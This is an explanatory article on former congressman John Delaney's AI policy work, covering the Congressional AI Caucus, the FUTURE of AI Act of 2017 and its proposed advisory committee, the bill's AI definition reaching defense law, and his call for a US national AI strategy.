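# John Delaney on artificial intelligence and a US national AI strategy

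## John Delaney and the founding of the Congressional AI Caucus

John K. Delaney is an American banker and Democratic politician who represented Maryland's 6th district in the US House of Representatives from January 2013 to January 2019. He was among the first members of Congress to make artificial intelligence (AI) a main focus. According to the biography on his website, he had founded and led two companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange by age 40. He started HealthCare Financial Partners, which lent to small and mid-sized health care businesses, in 1993. In 2000 he founded CapitalSource, which lent to mid-sized companies more generally, and he led it until he ran for Congress in 2012. In the House he sat on the Financial Services Committee and the Joint Economic Committee, neither of which oversees science or technology policy.

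Delaney announced a run for president on July 28, 2017, before any other Democrat in the 2020 field, and withdrew on January 31, 2020. He then returned to banking. In 2021, he and several investment firms put $369 million into Congressional Bank, a small lender founded in 2003, and took control of it, according to Oninvest's *Forbright shares rose in early trading*. Delaney renamed it Forbright the next year. He is now the bank's executive chairman, and chairman and chief executive of its parent company, according to Forbright Bank's official profile, *John Delaney*. His wife, April McClain Delaney, has held his old House seat since 2025.

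Delaney used a congressional caucus to work on AI before he proposed a federal advisory committee and called for a national AI strategy. A caucus is an informal group of members of Congress who share an interest; it cannot hold official hearings, report bills or issue rules. A federal advisory committee is a panel, usually with outside members, that advises a federal agency or official and also cannot make rules. Delaney proposed one in the FUTURE of AI Act of December 2017, which had a matching companion bill in the Senate. A national AI strategy is a government-wide plan that sets goals for AI and assigns money, agencies and policies to them. In Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*, he called the lack of one "a huge problem".

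### The launch

Delaney launched the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus on May 24, 2017, according to the date given for the launch announcement on *Our Mission*, a page of the caucus's archived website. The announcement from Delaney's office, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, named Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair. It also named five other members, all Democrats: Jared Polis of Colorado, Derek Kilmer of Washington, Anna Eshoo of California, André Carson of Indiana and Debbie Dingell of Michigan. Olson was therefore the only Republican named in the announcement of a caucus described as bipartisan.

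The caucus's stated goal was to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of advances in AI, and to try to make sure that rapid innovation "benefits Americans as fully as possible." It would bring together experts from universities, government and private companies. Delaney compared AI to the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor, and argued that lawmakers could either prepare for it or "get caught flat-footed." His first step was to listen to people building the technology and to experts modelling its effects. Olson later gave the caucus's motto as "Educate then Legislate."

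With seven members, the caucus was small for the House. *Congressional Member Organizations* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) counted 703 informal member groups in the House in January 2017, with an average of 21 members each. The average representative reported belonging to 34 of them. The total for both chambers had grown from 350 in the Congress that began in 2003 to 800 in the one that began in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Starting a caucus was easy and common, but Delaney's had an unusual subject.

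### 2015 or 2017?

In the launch announcement, Delaney's office said he had "first founded the AI Caucus in 2015," but news reports from the time give a later date. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) says Delaney and Olson founded the group in May 2017, as does the introduction to an October 2017 NPR interview with both men, published in WGBH's *Lawmakers* (2017).

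House records support Delaney. The Committee on House Administration keeps the official register of caucuses, and its *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2015) already listed the Congressional Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus in the edition of June 30, 2015, with Delaney as its only officer. In the committee's 2016 edition, updated on July 18, Delaney was still the only officer and there was still no Republican co-chair.

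The registration rules explain the two dates. Caucuses must register again in each two-year Congress, as the Committee on House Administration explains in *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*. Delaney registered his in the first half of 2015, for the 114th Congress. That registration ended in January 2017, and in May he announced the caucus again for the 115th Congress, this time with Olson and five other members. Reporters who first encountered the group that spring mistook the relaunch for the founding.

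The caucus probably did very little in its first two years, and Delaney seems to have only reserved the name in 2015. To register a caucus, a member only has to send the committee a letter with its name, purpose, officers and a staff contact. The register lists only officers, so the caucus may have had other members. But no briefing, event or public statement by the caucus is known from 2015 or 2016. The launch announcement would probably have mentioned any earlier work, but the only activity it describes is meetings with experts "this Congress".

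Even so, the early registration is some evidence of Delaney's interest. The first congressional hearing on AI took place on November 30, 2016, according to the Office of Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). By then Delaney's caucus had been on the House register for at least seventeen months. Delaney deserves the credit for registering it, but Olson has a good claim to be co-founder of the group that actually met, and Forbright's profile of Delaney uses the word "co-founded".

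### The first briefing and the industry objection

IBM hosted the inaugural briefing on June 28, 2017. Delaney appeared before reporters that day with David Kenny, the IBM executive in charge of its AI product, Watson, and Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*. The council was a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Apple, and Garfield offered its help in educating Congress about AI. Delaney said that education was the caucus's main purpose, at least at first, and that it was too early to consider many legislative options. Nextgov called it rare for a caucus to have no clear legislative agenda.

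The caucus could be criticised for being too close to the industry. It was meant to teach lawmakers about AI, so it depended heavily on who taught them, and a company that sold AI had provided the first briefing. Kenny also had a position to promote. He had recently written an open letter to Congress dismissing both a tax on automation and a universal basic income as "short term cop-outs", and urging investment in skills instead. All three men at the briefing played down the prospect of mass job losses. Neither news account mentions a union official or a sceptical economist who might have argued otherwise.

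House rules make this kind of dependence likely. According to the Congressional Research Service, members may not, with limited exceptions, give a caucus congressional office space, lend it money or use their free mailing privilege to support its work. The AI Caucus's staff contact in 2015 and 2016 was an aide in Delaney's office. A caucus with so few resources will tend to accept help from any interested group that can provide a room and a speaker, and in 2017 those groups were technology companies.

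However, at the same briefing Delaney left open a wider set of policies than Kenny's letter did, including public wage support for some jobs, and he said that Congress might need to legislate if companies did too little to make their algorithms transparent. (Kenny also supported transparency, which he presented as a strength of Watson.) The caucus also heard from at least one academic. An archived congressional page, *Videos*, lists an online discussion on October 3, 2017 with Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, although the other guest was Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google's X laboratory. Two events are limited evidence, but they suggest that the caucus drew on a narrow circle of people who were mostly optimistic about AI. I would not call that capture.

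A second, weaker version of the objection concerns money. In March 2018 Cheryl Chumley, an opinion columnist for The Washington Times (2018), listed donations to caucus members, using figures from the campaign finance website OpenSecrets. She suggested that the members were well placed to push policies that would enrich themselves. For Delaney, she listed $70,600 from JPMorgan Chase between 2011 and 2018. The link to AI was that the bank had begun to use it in trading.

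Delaney had spent two decades in finance before he entered Congress, where he sat on the committee that oversees banks. Either fact explains the donations from JPMorgan far better than AI does. The total also covers a period that began four years before he registered the caucus. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such a total normally combines gifts from a firm's employees and its political action committee. The column's other figures vary in relevance. Kilmer's $19,200 from Microsoft in the 2017–2018 election cycle at least came from a large AI developer, but Microsoft is also one of the biggest employers in his home state. Polis received $73,250 over eleven years from people at the Foundry Group, a venture capital firm with some AI investments. Chumley did not identify any caucus decision that a donor had wanted, and the caucus did not make any.

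### What the caucus did, and what came after Delaney

For the rest of the 115th Congress, the caucus held discussions and put out statements. Its most substantial product was the FUTURE of AI Act, which Delaney and Olson introduced in the House on December 12, 2017, the same day that Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced the Senate version. In *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Office of Todd Young called the bill the first of its kind. A caucus cannot introduce legislation, but Delaney and Olson were its two chairs, and working together on it presumably helped them agree on a text. The bill came less than seven months after the caucus launched, so the "educate" stage of its motto was brief.

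Delaney did not seek re-election in 2018. On December 4 he, Olson and Dingell took part in a public discussion of AI organised by Axios (2018). Olson marked the occasion with a farewell statement, *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership* (Office of Pete Olson), in which he called Delaney "a trailblazer" and credited the caucus with advancing "Congressional knowledge of AI" by bringing together experts, lawmakers and stakeholders. This was praise from Delaney's co-chair, and no one seems to have measured what members learned. *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* (GovCIO Media) reports that Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, then replaced Delaney as co-chair alongside Olson.

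The best case that the caucus directly affected policy dates from after Delaney's departure. In August 2020 Olson and Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat, led a bipartisan letter pressing the Trump administration to release guidance on AI for federal agencies that year. The White House released it in November, and the two members applauded, according to The Katy News' *Trump Administration Issues Artificial Intelligence Guidance Following Olson, DelBene Urging* (2020). The headline implies that the letter prompted the release, but the order of events alone cannot establish that. The request to release guidance suggests that officials were already working on it, so at most the members hurried it along. The report also identifies DelBene as co-chair of a different group, the Women's High Tech Coalition.

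When House leaders wanted a position on AI, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up a task force separate from the caucus, with Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu as its chairs. It worked with the committees with jurisdiction over AI and delivered a report in December 2024. In the announcement, the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Johnson thanked the task force for giving Congress "a better understanding" of AI, which was the job Delaney had set the caucus seven years earlier. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was then the caucus's vice chair, also sat on the task force, according to the Gazette Leader's *Rep. Beyer tapped for bipartisan task force on AI*.

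A caucus also can't get anything done when the House stops working. During a fight over the speakership, the AI Caucus's vice chair complained that everything, including AI bills, had "slow[ed] down to stop", according to MeriTalk's *House AI Caucus*.

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus still existed in July 2026, more than seven years after Delaney left Congress. Its four chairs were Democrats Beyer and Doris Matsui and Republicans Obernolte and Michael McCaul. Its mission statement repeats the goal from Delaney's 2017 announcement almost word for word.

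Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019. It lists 15 bills that became law, while the House caucus's home page gives its mission and its chairs' names but has no such list. The Senate group compiled its own list, however, and has no more formal power than the House one, so its members could have written and passed the same bills through their committees without it. It also started two years after Delaney's relaunch, when AI had moved further up the agenda in Washington. Still, the list shows that members of an AI caucus can get laws passed, which makes it harder to attribute the House caucus's lack of a comparable record to the limits of a caucus alone.

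In January 2026, Obernolte chaired a subcommittee hearing at which the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, testified. His position as subcommittee chairman let him summon such a witness to an official hearing, which a caucus chair cannot do. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, he called on Congress to "step up to the plate". He has since published a draft of a broad AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, a House colleague who supports the draft said it builds on the work of the 2024 task force.

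## The FUTURE of AI Act and its proposed advisory committee

Delaney introduced H.R. 4625, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, in the U.S. House of Representatives. (FUTURE stands for "Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution".) The short bill's only substantive requirement was that the Secretary of Commerce set up a federal advisory committee on AI, and almost all the rest of the text describes that committee. The bill had six original cosponsors: Olson, the only Republican, and the Democrats Ted Lieu, Ro Khanna and Mark DeSaulnier of California, Emanuel Cleaver of Missouri and Michael Doyle of Pennsylvania. None of the five Democrats who had joined Delaney and Olson at the caucus's launch was among them.

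Cantwell sponsored the Senate companion bill, S. 2217, with Young and Markey. Its text was identical to the House bill's, as Aaron Gin noted on the patent-law blog Patent Docs. In the launch announcement, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2017), Delaney said the bill "starts the process, by bringing together experts and policymakers".

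### Three definitions

The bill defines AI through five overlapping descriptions. One covers systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances" without much human oversight, or that learn from experience. The others cover:

- systems that think like humans, such as neural networks
- systems that act like humans, for example by passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation
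- techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task
- systems that act rationally, meaning that they perceive, plan and act to reach a goal

A spam filter that learns from its mistakes would qualify as AI under the bill, and so would a warehouse robot. The more human-like a system is at its tasks, the more it counts as AI under the bill's definition. This is an odd measure, since a chess program can beat any person by searching through positions in a way that no person could.

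The bill defines narrow AI as AI that addresses a specific application, such as translation, image recognition or driving. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "notional future" system whose behavior is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors".

The drafters almost certainly took the AGI definition from a 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council. The passage, which Robotics Law Journal (2016) reproduced, matches the bill nearly word for word until its end, where the report refers only to "cognitive tasks". The drafters added emotional and social behavior, which made the definition harder to meet. The 2016 report also described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI and found that decades of research had made little progress in crossing it. Given this official view, it is not surprising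 that the bill defines AGI but doesn't discuss its risks.

### Remit, members and money

The committee would have advised the Secretary on the development of both kinds of AI. The bill lists ten subjects for advice: competitiveness, the workforce, education, ethics training for technologists, open sharing of data and research, international cooperation, accountability and legal rights, bias in machine learning, rural communities, and government efficiency. It also lists twelve questions for study, which partly overlap with those subjects. They include whether AI and robots would displace or create jobs, how bias enters through the choice of training data, how AI affects privacy, and whether the technology would outpace consumer protection laws. A final item would have let the committee study anything else it thought appropriate.

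The Secretary would have appointed 19 voting members after consulting the senior Republican and Democrat on the commerce committee in each chamber. Five seats were for academics and researchers, six for private industry (at least one from a small business), six for civil society (at least two from civil liberties or civil rights groups) and two for organized labor. Eight federal bodies would each have had at least one nonvoting seat: the Departments of Education, Justice, Labor and Transportation, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation, and the National Science and Technology Council. Industry would have held fewer than a third of the votes, and the membership would have been broader than the range of people the AI Caucus heard from in its first months.

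The committee could have held hearings and taken testimony, but it could not have compelled witnesses to appear. It could also have formed subcommittees, made agreements with outside experts, and sent recommendations to Congress and to any federal agency. It could have issued guidelines, but the bill did not require anyone to follow them.

Funding was the weakest part of the committee's design. The Department of Commerce would have paid for the committee out of its existing budget, but the committee could also have solicited private donations for up to half of its spending in any year. The bill did not exclude donors with a stake in the committee's advice, so AI companies could have provided that half, and it did not require the committee to publish its donors' names.

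### The timetable

Under the bill, the committee would have had 540 days from enactment to send its report to the Secretary and Congress. The Secretary would then have had 90 days after receiving it to send Congress recommendations. If the bill had become law on the day Delaney introduced it, December 12, 2017, the report would have been due by June 5, 2019, and the recommendations by September 3. Delaney had left the House by then and was running for president.

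The 540 days would have started at enactment, so any time the Secretary spent choosing members would have shortened the committee's study. The bill set no deadline for appointing them.

Later events suggest how large that loss could have been. Congress created a similar body, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), in a law that took effect on January 1, 2021. The Commerce Department did not announce the committee and ask for nominations until September 8, according to IPWatchdog's *Commerce Department Announces National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021). The same 250-day delay after enactment would have left Delaney's committee with 290 days and no members yet. In a summary of its work to May 2024, NAIAC (2024) said it was finishing its second year of service, which implies that its members started around May 2022. On that schedule, Delaney's committee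 would have had about two months for its whole study.

### What the bill left out

The Commerce Department's duties under the bill were to set up the committee, help pay for it and respond to its report. The bill did not order a national AI strategy, create any regulation or authorize new spending. The announcement from Cantwell's office described the bill as making the department "responsible for leading government policy on artificial intelligence", but the text gives the department no such role.

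Neither list of subjects includes military use of AI. Both also omit the possibility that people might lose control of advanced systems, although the bill defines AGI and puts its development within the committee's general remit. The committee could have taken up both subjects under the item for other matters, but with twelve assigned questions and 540 days, it would probably not have added more.

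The military omission is the more surprising of the two because two months earlier, in October 2017, Delaney had told NPR that he wanted government departments to report their "best guesses" about AI over the next five, 10 and 25 years. He named the Treasury for financial markets, the Department of Defense for weapons, and the Department of Labor for employment. Of these, the bill names only Labor, which would have had a nonvoting seat and no duty to make forecasts. The Secretary of Commerce could have invited the other two. The drafters may have wanted to keep a Commerce Department committee to civilian questions, or to avoid sending the bill to another congressional committee, but neither motive is on record.

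### Reception and fate

The first reactions were positive. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the bill "very thoughtful and timely" in Cantwell's announcement. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, also welcomed it, but the headline of its statement, *US Risk Losing AI Leadership Without National Strategy* (2017), shows that it thought the bill fell short of a national strategy.

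*Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress*, a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes support among lawmakers but does not explicitly endorse the bill. EPIC is sometimes counted as a supporter, and it was plainly sympathetic, since the notice mentions its own campaign for algorithmic transparency. The word "oversight" overstates the role of the committee, which could only advise.

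The most detailed criticism came from the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank that had advised members of Congress as they drafted the bill. Caleb Watney, a technology policy associate there, said the institute had warned against a commission with its own rulemaking power, according to Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs*. The finished bill gave the committee no such power, but R Street still doubted it would work.

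In R Street's *Washington's growing AI anxiety*, the institute argued that over a dozen subjects in a year and a half were too many for 19 people, only five of them academics. It preferred several specialized committees in different agencies, such as one at the Department of Labor on displaced workers. It also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had once advised Congress on technical questions. (R Street added that the bill left out defense and "cyber issues". That was right about defense, but the bill does mention cybersecurity, as an area where AI might save the government money.)

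The best argument against splitting the committee up is that many of the hard questions involve more than one agency. If an automated hiring tool discriminates, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Federal Trade Commission all have an interest, and each would have been represented on the committee. The committee could also have used subcommittees and outside experts to study issues in more depth than its 19 members could alone. Congress had no general survey of AI policy from such a body, and even a shallow one could have been useful. These arguments don't address the complaint about time, which the missing appointment deadline made worse.

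R Street's other worry was the bill's definition of AI. It argued that putting a definition into law so early would probably make that definition the basis of future policy. This turned out to be R Street's best prediction, though it seemed a minor point at the time because the definition applied only within the bill and the committee could revise it.

Neither chamber voted on the bill. The House sent it to six committees: Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology; Education and the Workforce; Foreign Affairs; Judiciary; and Oversight and Government Reform. Delaney sat on none of them. He promoted the bill in a 2018 op-ed for Wired. It ended with eight cosponsors, six Democrats and two Republicans, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. The last recorded action on the House bill was its referral to a research subcommittee on May 22, 2018, and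 the Senate version saw no action after the day it was introduced.

### The definition in defense law

On August 13, 2018, less than three months after that last referral, President Trump signed the defense authorization act for 2019. Section 238, on AI at the Department of Defense, contains a five-part definition that closely resembles Delaney's. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces it in full. Like Delaney's, the definition begins with systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight" and ends with goal-seeking software agents and robots. But it adds that a system learns "when exposed to data sets", merges thinking and acting like a human into one item, and drops both the Turing test and the sentence that made AI a matter of degree.

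The wording probably passed through a bill by Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on military technology. On March 20, 2018, she proposed a national security commission on AI in a bill that already contained the section 238 definition. Gin (2018) noted at the time that the bill was "very similar" to earlier AI bills and identical in places. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) described Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the AI commission that became law in the same defense act.

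Stefanik's language probably derives from H.R. 4625, but no known statement by her or her staff confirms it. Some of the shared wording could have come from elsewhere, because thinking like a human and acting rationally are standard textbook categories. The opening clause about unpredictable circumstances is harder to explain that way. People who worked on defense also knew Delaney's definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* quoted it in April 2018 because the government had no official definition, and the January 2019 edition replaced it with the one in section 238.

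Congress meant section 238's definition to be provisional and told the Secretary of Defense to produce one by August 13, 2019. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* that the Secretary missed the deadline. The provisional text then became a template for other federal definitions, according to Mark Dalton, who wrote Aspen Digital's 2026 commentary. Dalton objects that the definition is broad enough to include ordinary software, which causes problems when officials use it for regulation. He works at R Street, which had given the same warning before, but by 2026 it had an example to point to. The FUTURE of AI Act probably supplied the military's definition of AI, even though the bill left out military AI.

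### The National AI Advisory Committee

The advisory committee took longer to establish. Cantwell, Young and Markey reintroduced their bill in May 2020, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 22. The sponsors had added the use of AI in law enforcement as a subject, according to the Senate committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*. Olson and Jerry McNerney, by then the AI Caucus's co-chairs, introduced a House version that July. This bill did not pass on its own either.

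By then the House had a larger bill on the same subject. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, had introduced H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, in March, with Olson and McNerney among the cosponsors. It set up a federal AI research program and an advisory committee under the Secretary of Energy. Congress passed a revised version as part of the defense authorization act for 2021, and its advisory committee provision is in the U.S. Code section titled *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*.

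| | H.R. 4625 (2017) | H.R. 6216 as introduced (2020) | The law (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whom the committee advises | Secretary of Commerce | President and AI Initiative Office | President and AI Initiative Office |
| Size | 19 voting members | No number | No number |
| Seats for organized labor | Two | None | None |
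| Advice on displaced workers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice on AI systems that break the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice on rural communities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice on streamlining government | Yes | No | Yes |
| First report due after enactment | 540 days | One year | One year |

H.R. 6216 gave its committee nine duties, and the law gives it thirteen. All four additions closely match parts of H.R. 4625, including phrases such as "technological displacement" and the list "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery". Congress also moved the committee to the Commerce Department, where Delaney and Cantwell had wanted it, and gave it a subcommittee on law enforcement, the subject the senators had added in 2020. These similarities seem very unlikely to be a coincidence.

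The sponsors have also claimed the connection. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Reacts to Senate Artificial Intelligence Forum*, Cantwell's staff wrote that the FUTURE of AI Act "passed through" the 2020 law. That somewhat overstates the connection, because the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020) traces the law to H.R. 6216, which did supply its framework. Congress appears to have taken the advisory committee proposed by Johnson and Lucas and added most of what was distinctive in Cantwell's. The sponsors' statements and the text therefore both document the law's descent from the 2020 bill. Delaney's part was earlier and smaller. He sponsored the original bill in the House, but he had been out of Congress for two years when the law took effect, and Cantwell and Olson had kept the idea going.

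The law also differs from Delaney's bill in several ways. It names civil rights and disability rights groups as sources of members but reserves no seats for unions, and it has no donation rule. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence in setting up the committee, which partly fills the military gap. The committee must advise on progress toward AGI and on whether the government is dealing adequately with safety, and it is exempt from the rule that normally ends an advisory committee after two years. The law also defines AI differently, as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition from H.R. 4625 went into a separate law.

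NAIAC had produced two annual reports by May 2024, the first of which contained 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions. The committee also published shorter papers on particular subjects. An archived January 2025 copy of its website, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), lists findings on AI safety and recommendations on government procurement, scientific research and public reporting about high-risk AI. These papers count against R Street's view that a general committee could not do focused work, though NAIAC had years to produce them and Delaney's committee would have had months.

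There is less evidence that anyone acted on the advice. The best example is that Young and Cantwell drew on NAIAC's reports for parts of a later bill, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*. But they had helped create the committee, so they had reason to show that it was useful.

On January 28, 2025, NAIAC voted for a draft report to the new Trump administration on ten priority areas, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The committee appears to have been inactive since. NIST, which manages it, had no meetings scheduled when it updated its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page on July 22, 2026. The page doesn't list the members, though readers can request a list by email. NIST still accepts nominations.

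The Trump administration has terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026), but NPR does not name NAIAC among them. Because Congress created NAIAC by statute, abolishing it would take another law, but an administration can leave it idle without new legislation. In January 2026, the House Science Committee was considering whether to reauthorize the National AI Initiative Act, according to the charter for its hearing *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Reauthorization would give Congress a chance to revive NAIAC or drop it.

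## The call for a national AI strategy

The FUTURE of AI Act would have produced advice about AI, but Delaney also wanted the government to have a plan. He argued for one in a Wired op-ed prompted by a recent visit to Washington by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose government had unveiled an AI strategy in March 2018. Huanqiu's *美媒干着急* (2018), a Chinese news report, dates the op-ed to May 20, 2018. The report appeared two days later and summarised the op-ed as Wired's own view.

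Delaney's argument had four premises:

1. France, China and the European Union are acting on AI, with public money behind them.
2. The United States has no national AI plan, and the Trump administration has taken "little action".
3. Automation will affect the economy and the job market much as globalization did.
4. Without a national strategy and more public investment, a few companies may come to control "the most elemental science of the future".

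Delaney concluded that the country should spend more on research, encourage government and companies to work together, and prepare workers for change. Otherwise, he said, it was "in danger of falling behind". He presented his bill and the AI Caucus as ways of "starting the conversation".

Delaney's argument is weakest where he infers American decline from other countries' plans. He showed that competitors had plans, but he gave no evidence that publishing a plan makes a country better at AI. Two years later, a Carnegie Endowment survey of European AI policy (2020) still put the United States and China ahead, with France among the leaders only within Europe.

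His worry about a few companies is more persuasive, but he did not explain how a strategy would stop them. Public research money pays to train people and produce results that smaller firms can use, but the largest companies can hire those people and use those results too. Delaney was calmer in his 2018 interview with Bloomberg Law, where he said "I think we'll be fine" and even counted on the strength of American AI companies to help the government catch up.

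### The foreign plans

France's strategy grew out of *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of the French parliament. The prime minister assigned him the report on September 8, 2017, according to HIIG, a German institute for internet research, and he published it the following March. He took about a third of the time that Delaney's bill would have given its committee, although he led a small team and did not need 19 members to agree.

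In May 2018, Delaney wrote that France would invest €1.5 billion in AI research over five years. Macron had promised up to that amount for the whole effort to build a French AI industry, not just research, according to Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity*. The research strategy, which ministers presented after Delaney wrote, came to €665 million by 2022, according to Campus France's *Artificial intelligence*.

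Delaney was right about China, whose State Council issued a plan in July 2017 to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Hudson Institute's *Europe's AI Delusion* also describes this goal.

The European Union was at an earlier stage. On April 25, 2018, the European Commission raised its own AI research spending to €1.5 billion for 2018 through 2020. It also asked governments and companies to bring total European investment to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Delaney's phrase "billions in direct research spending" somewhat overstated the Commission's own share. A coordinated plan for the member states was still to come, according to The Economist's *Big data, small politics*. Delaney seems to have known this, because his closing lines credit only China and France with a plan.

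### Did the United States have no plan?

It had part of one, and Delaney did not mention it. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which the White House had ordered as a "national strategy for research and development". The plan set seven priorities for federal research:

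- long-term AI research
- collaboration between people and AI systems
- ethical, legal and social effects
- safety and security
- shared public datasets
- standards and benchmarks
- the need for AI researchers

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) steered federal money toward work that companies were unlikely to fund. A companion report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covered the state of the technology, regulation, fairness and weapons. That report was close to the "full assessment" that Delaney asked for in *Wired*. In December, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) dealt with jobs. It recommended investing in AI, training Americans for new work and helping workers through the change.

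*The new tech arms race* (Blackman, 2018), a trade-press review published in April 2018, counted an American blueprint among the seven most significant national AI strategies.

Delaney was still mostly right, because there was no strategy for the whole government. The 2016 plan covered only research, and it left each agency to follow its own priorities within its own budget. One of the plan's two recommendations was to develop a framework for carrying it out. The jobs report came out a month before Obama left office, so any action on it depended on Trump.

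The new administration kept the research plan, however. In November 2018 a White House committee was "refreshing" it, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018). The White House published the revised version in 2019, according to Next TV's *White House Updates AI R&D Plan*. Delaney's case would have been stronger if he had asked why the government was doing so little with its existing plans.

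The United States was not behind France in spending either, and it lacked coordination more than money. The 2016 plan put unclassified federal research on AI and related technologies at about $1.1 billion in 2015, and the White House later said this spending had grown by more than 40% since then. That implies at least $1.5 billion a year by 2018. France's €1.5 billion, spread evenly over five years, comes to roughly $360 million a year. The American economy was about seven times as large, so France promised more relative to the size of its economy, and the two governments may have counted different things as AI.

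### The case for a light hand

On May 10, 2018, ten days before the op-ed appeared, the White House held a summit on AI with more than 100 officials, academics and business leaders. The summit was closed to the press, according to Fox Business' *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, so it was presumably the "private meeting" that Delaney dismissed in Wired. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, then Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

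The committee brought together the government's most senior research officials to coordinate AI research across agencies and look for ways to give researchers access to federal data and computing power. Trump's budget request for 2019 had already been the first to name AI as a research priority. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) lists these steps along with others on driverless cars, drones and apprenticeships. The phrase "little action" was therefore unfair, although most of these steps concerned research or deregulation. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had no director more than 15 months into Trump's term.

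Kratsios argued that the United States already led the world. It had nearly twice as many AI startups as its closest competitor and more AI researchers than any other country. Private companies did most of the spending, and "command-control policies" could never keep up with them. He thought AI was in its infancy, so most of its benefits and dangers were unknown. The government should not regulate before it understood them, just as officials had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off. Strict rules would move the work abroad, as he believed they had with drones that delivered medicine in Rwanda.

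Quartz's *The US plan for AI* took the speech as a sign that the country would not follow the global trend toward large public investment in AI. But Kratsios said the government could not "sit idle" while the market sorted out the job losses he called "inevitable".

Delaney replied in July 2018, at a panel hosted by Politico. He called it "short-sighted" to think that AI was not yet affecting people's lives and said "the toothpaste is already out of the tube", according to Defense One's *U.S. Needs a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, Lawmakers and Experts Say*. He compared China's progress to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 pushed the United States into a long-term space program. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, was just as worried and said the best case was a tie with China. Walter Copan, the Trump appointee who ran NIST, said a strategy could help by, for example,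 picking research areas and setting ethical standards.

The reply is effective against the claim that it was too early to act, but less so against Kratsios's point about private spending. The Sputnik comparison is weak here too, because the government paid for the space race and could set its direction, while companies were paying for most of AI. However, Kratsios was mainly arguing against regulation, and Delaney had asked for very little of it. In Wired he wanted companies to use AI in line with "existing laws". A government can fund research, train workers and coordinate its agencies without adding rules for business, so the two men disagreed less on these subjects than it seemed.

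### The campaign's strategy

Delaney set out his own strategy during his presidential campaign, on an issues page headed "A National AI Strategy". Vote Smart's archived copy, *Issue Position* (2019), is dated January 1, 2019, but that date may be a placeholder, so the page could be older or newer than the executive order Trump signed in February 2019.

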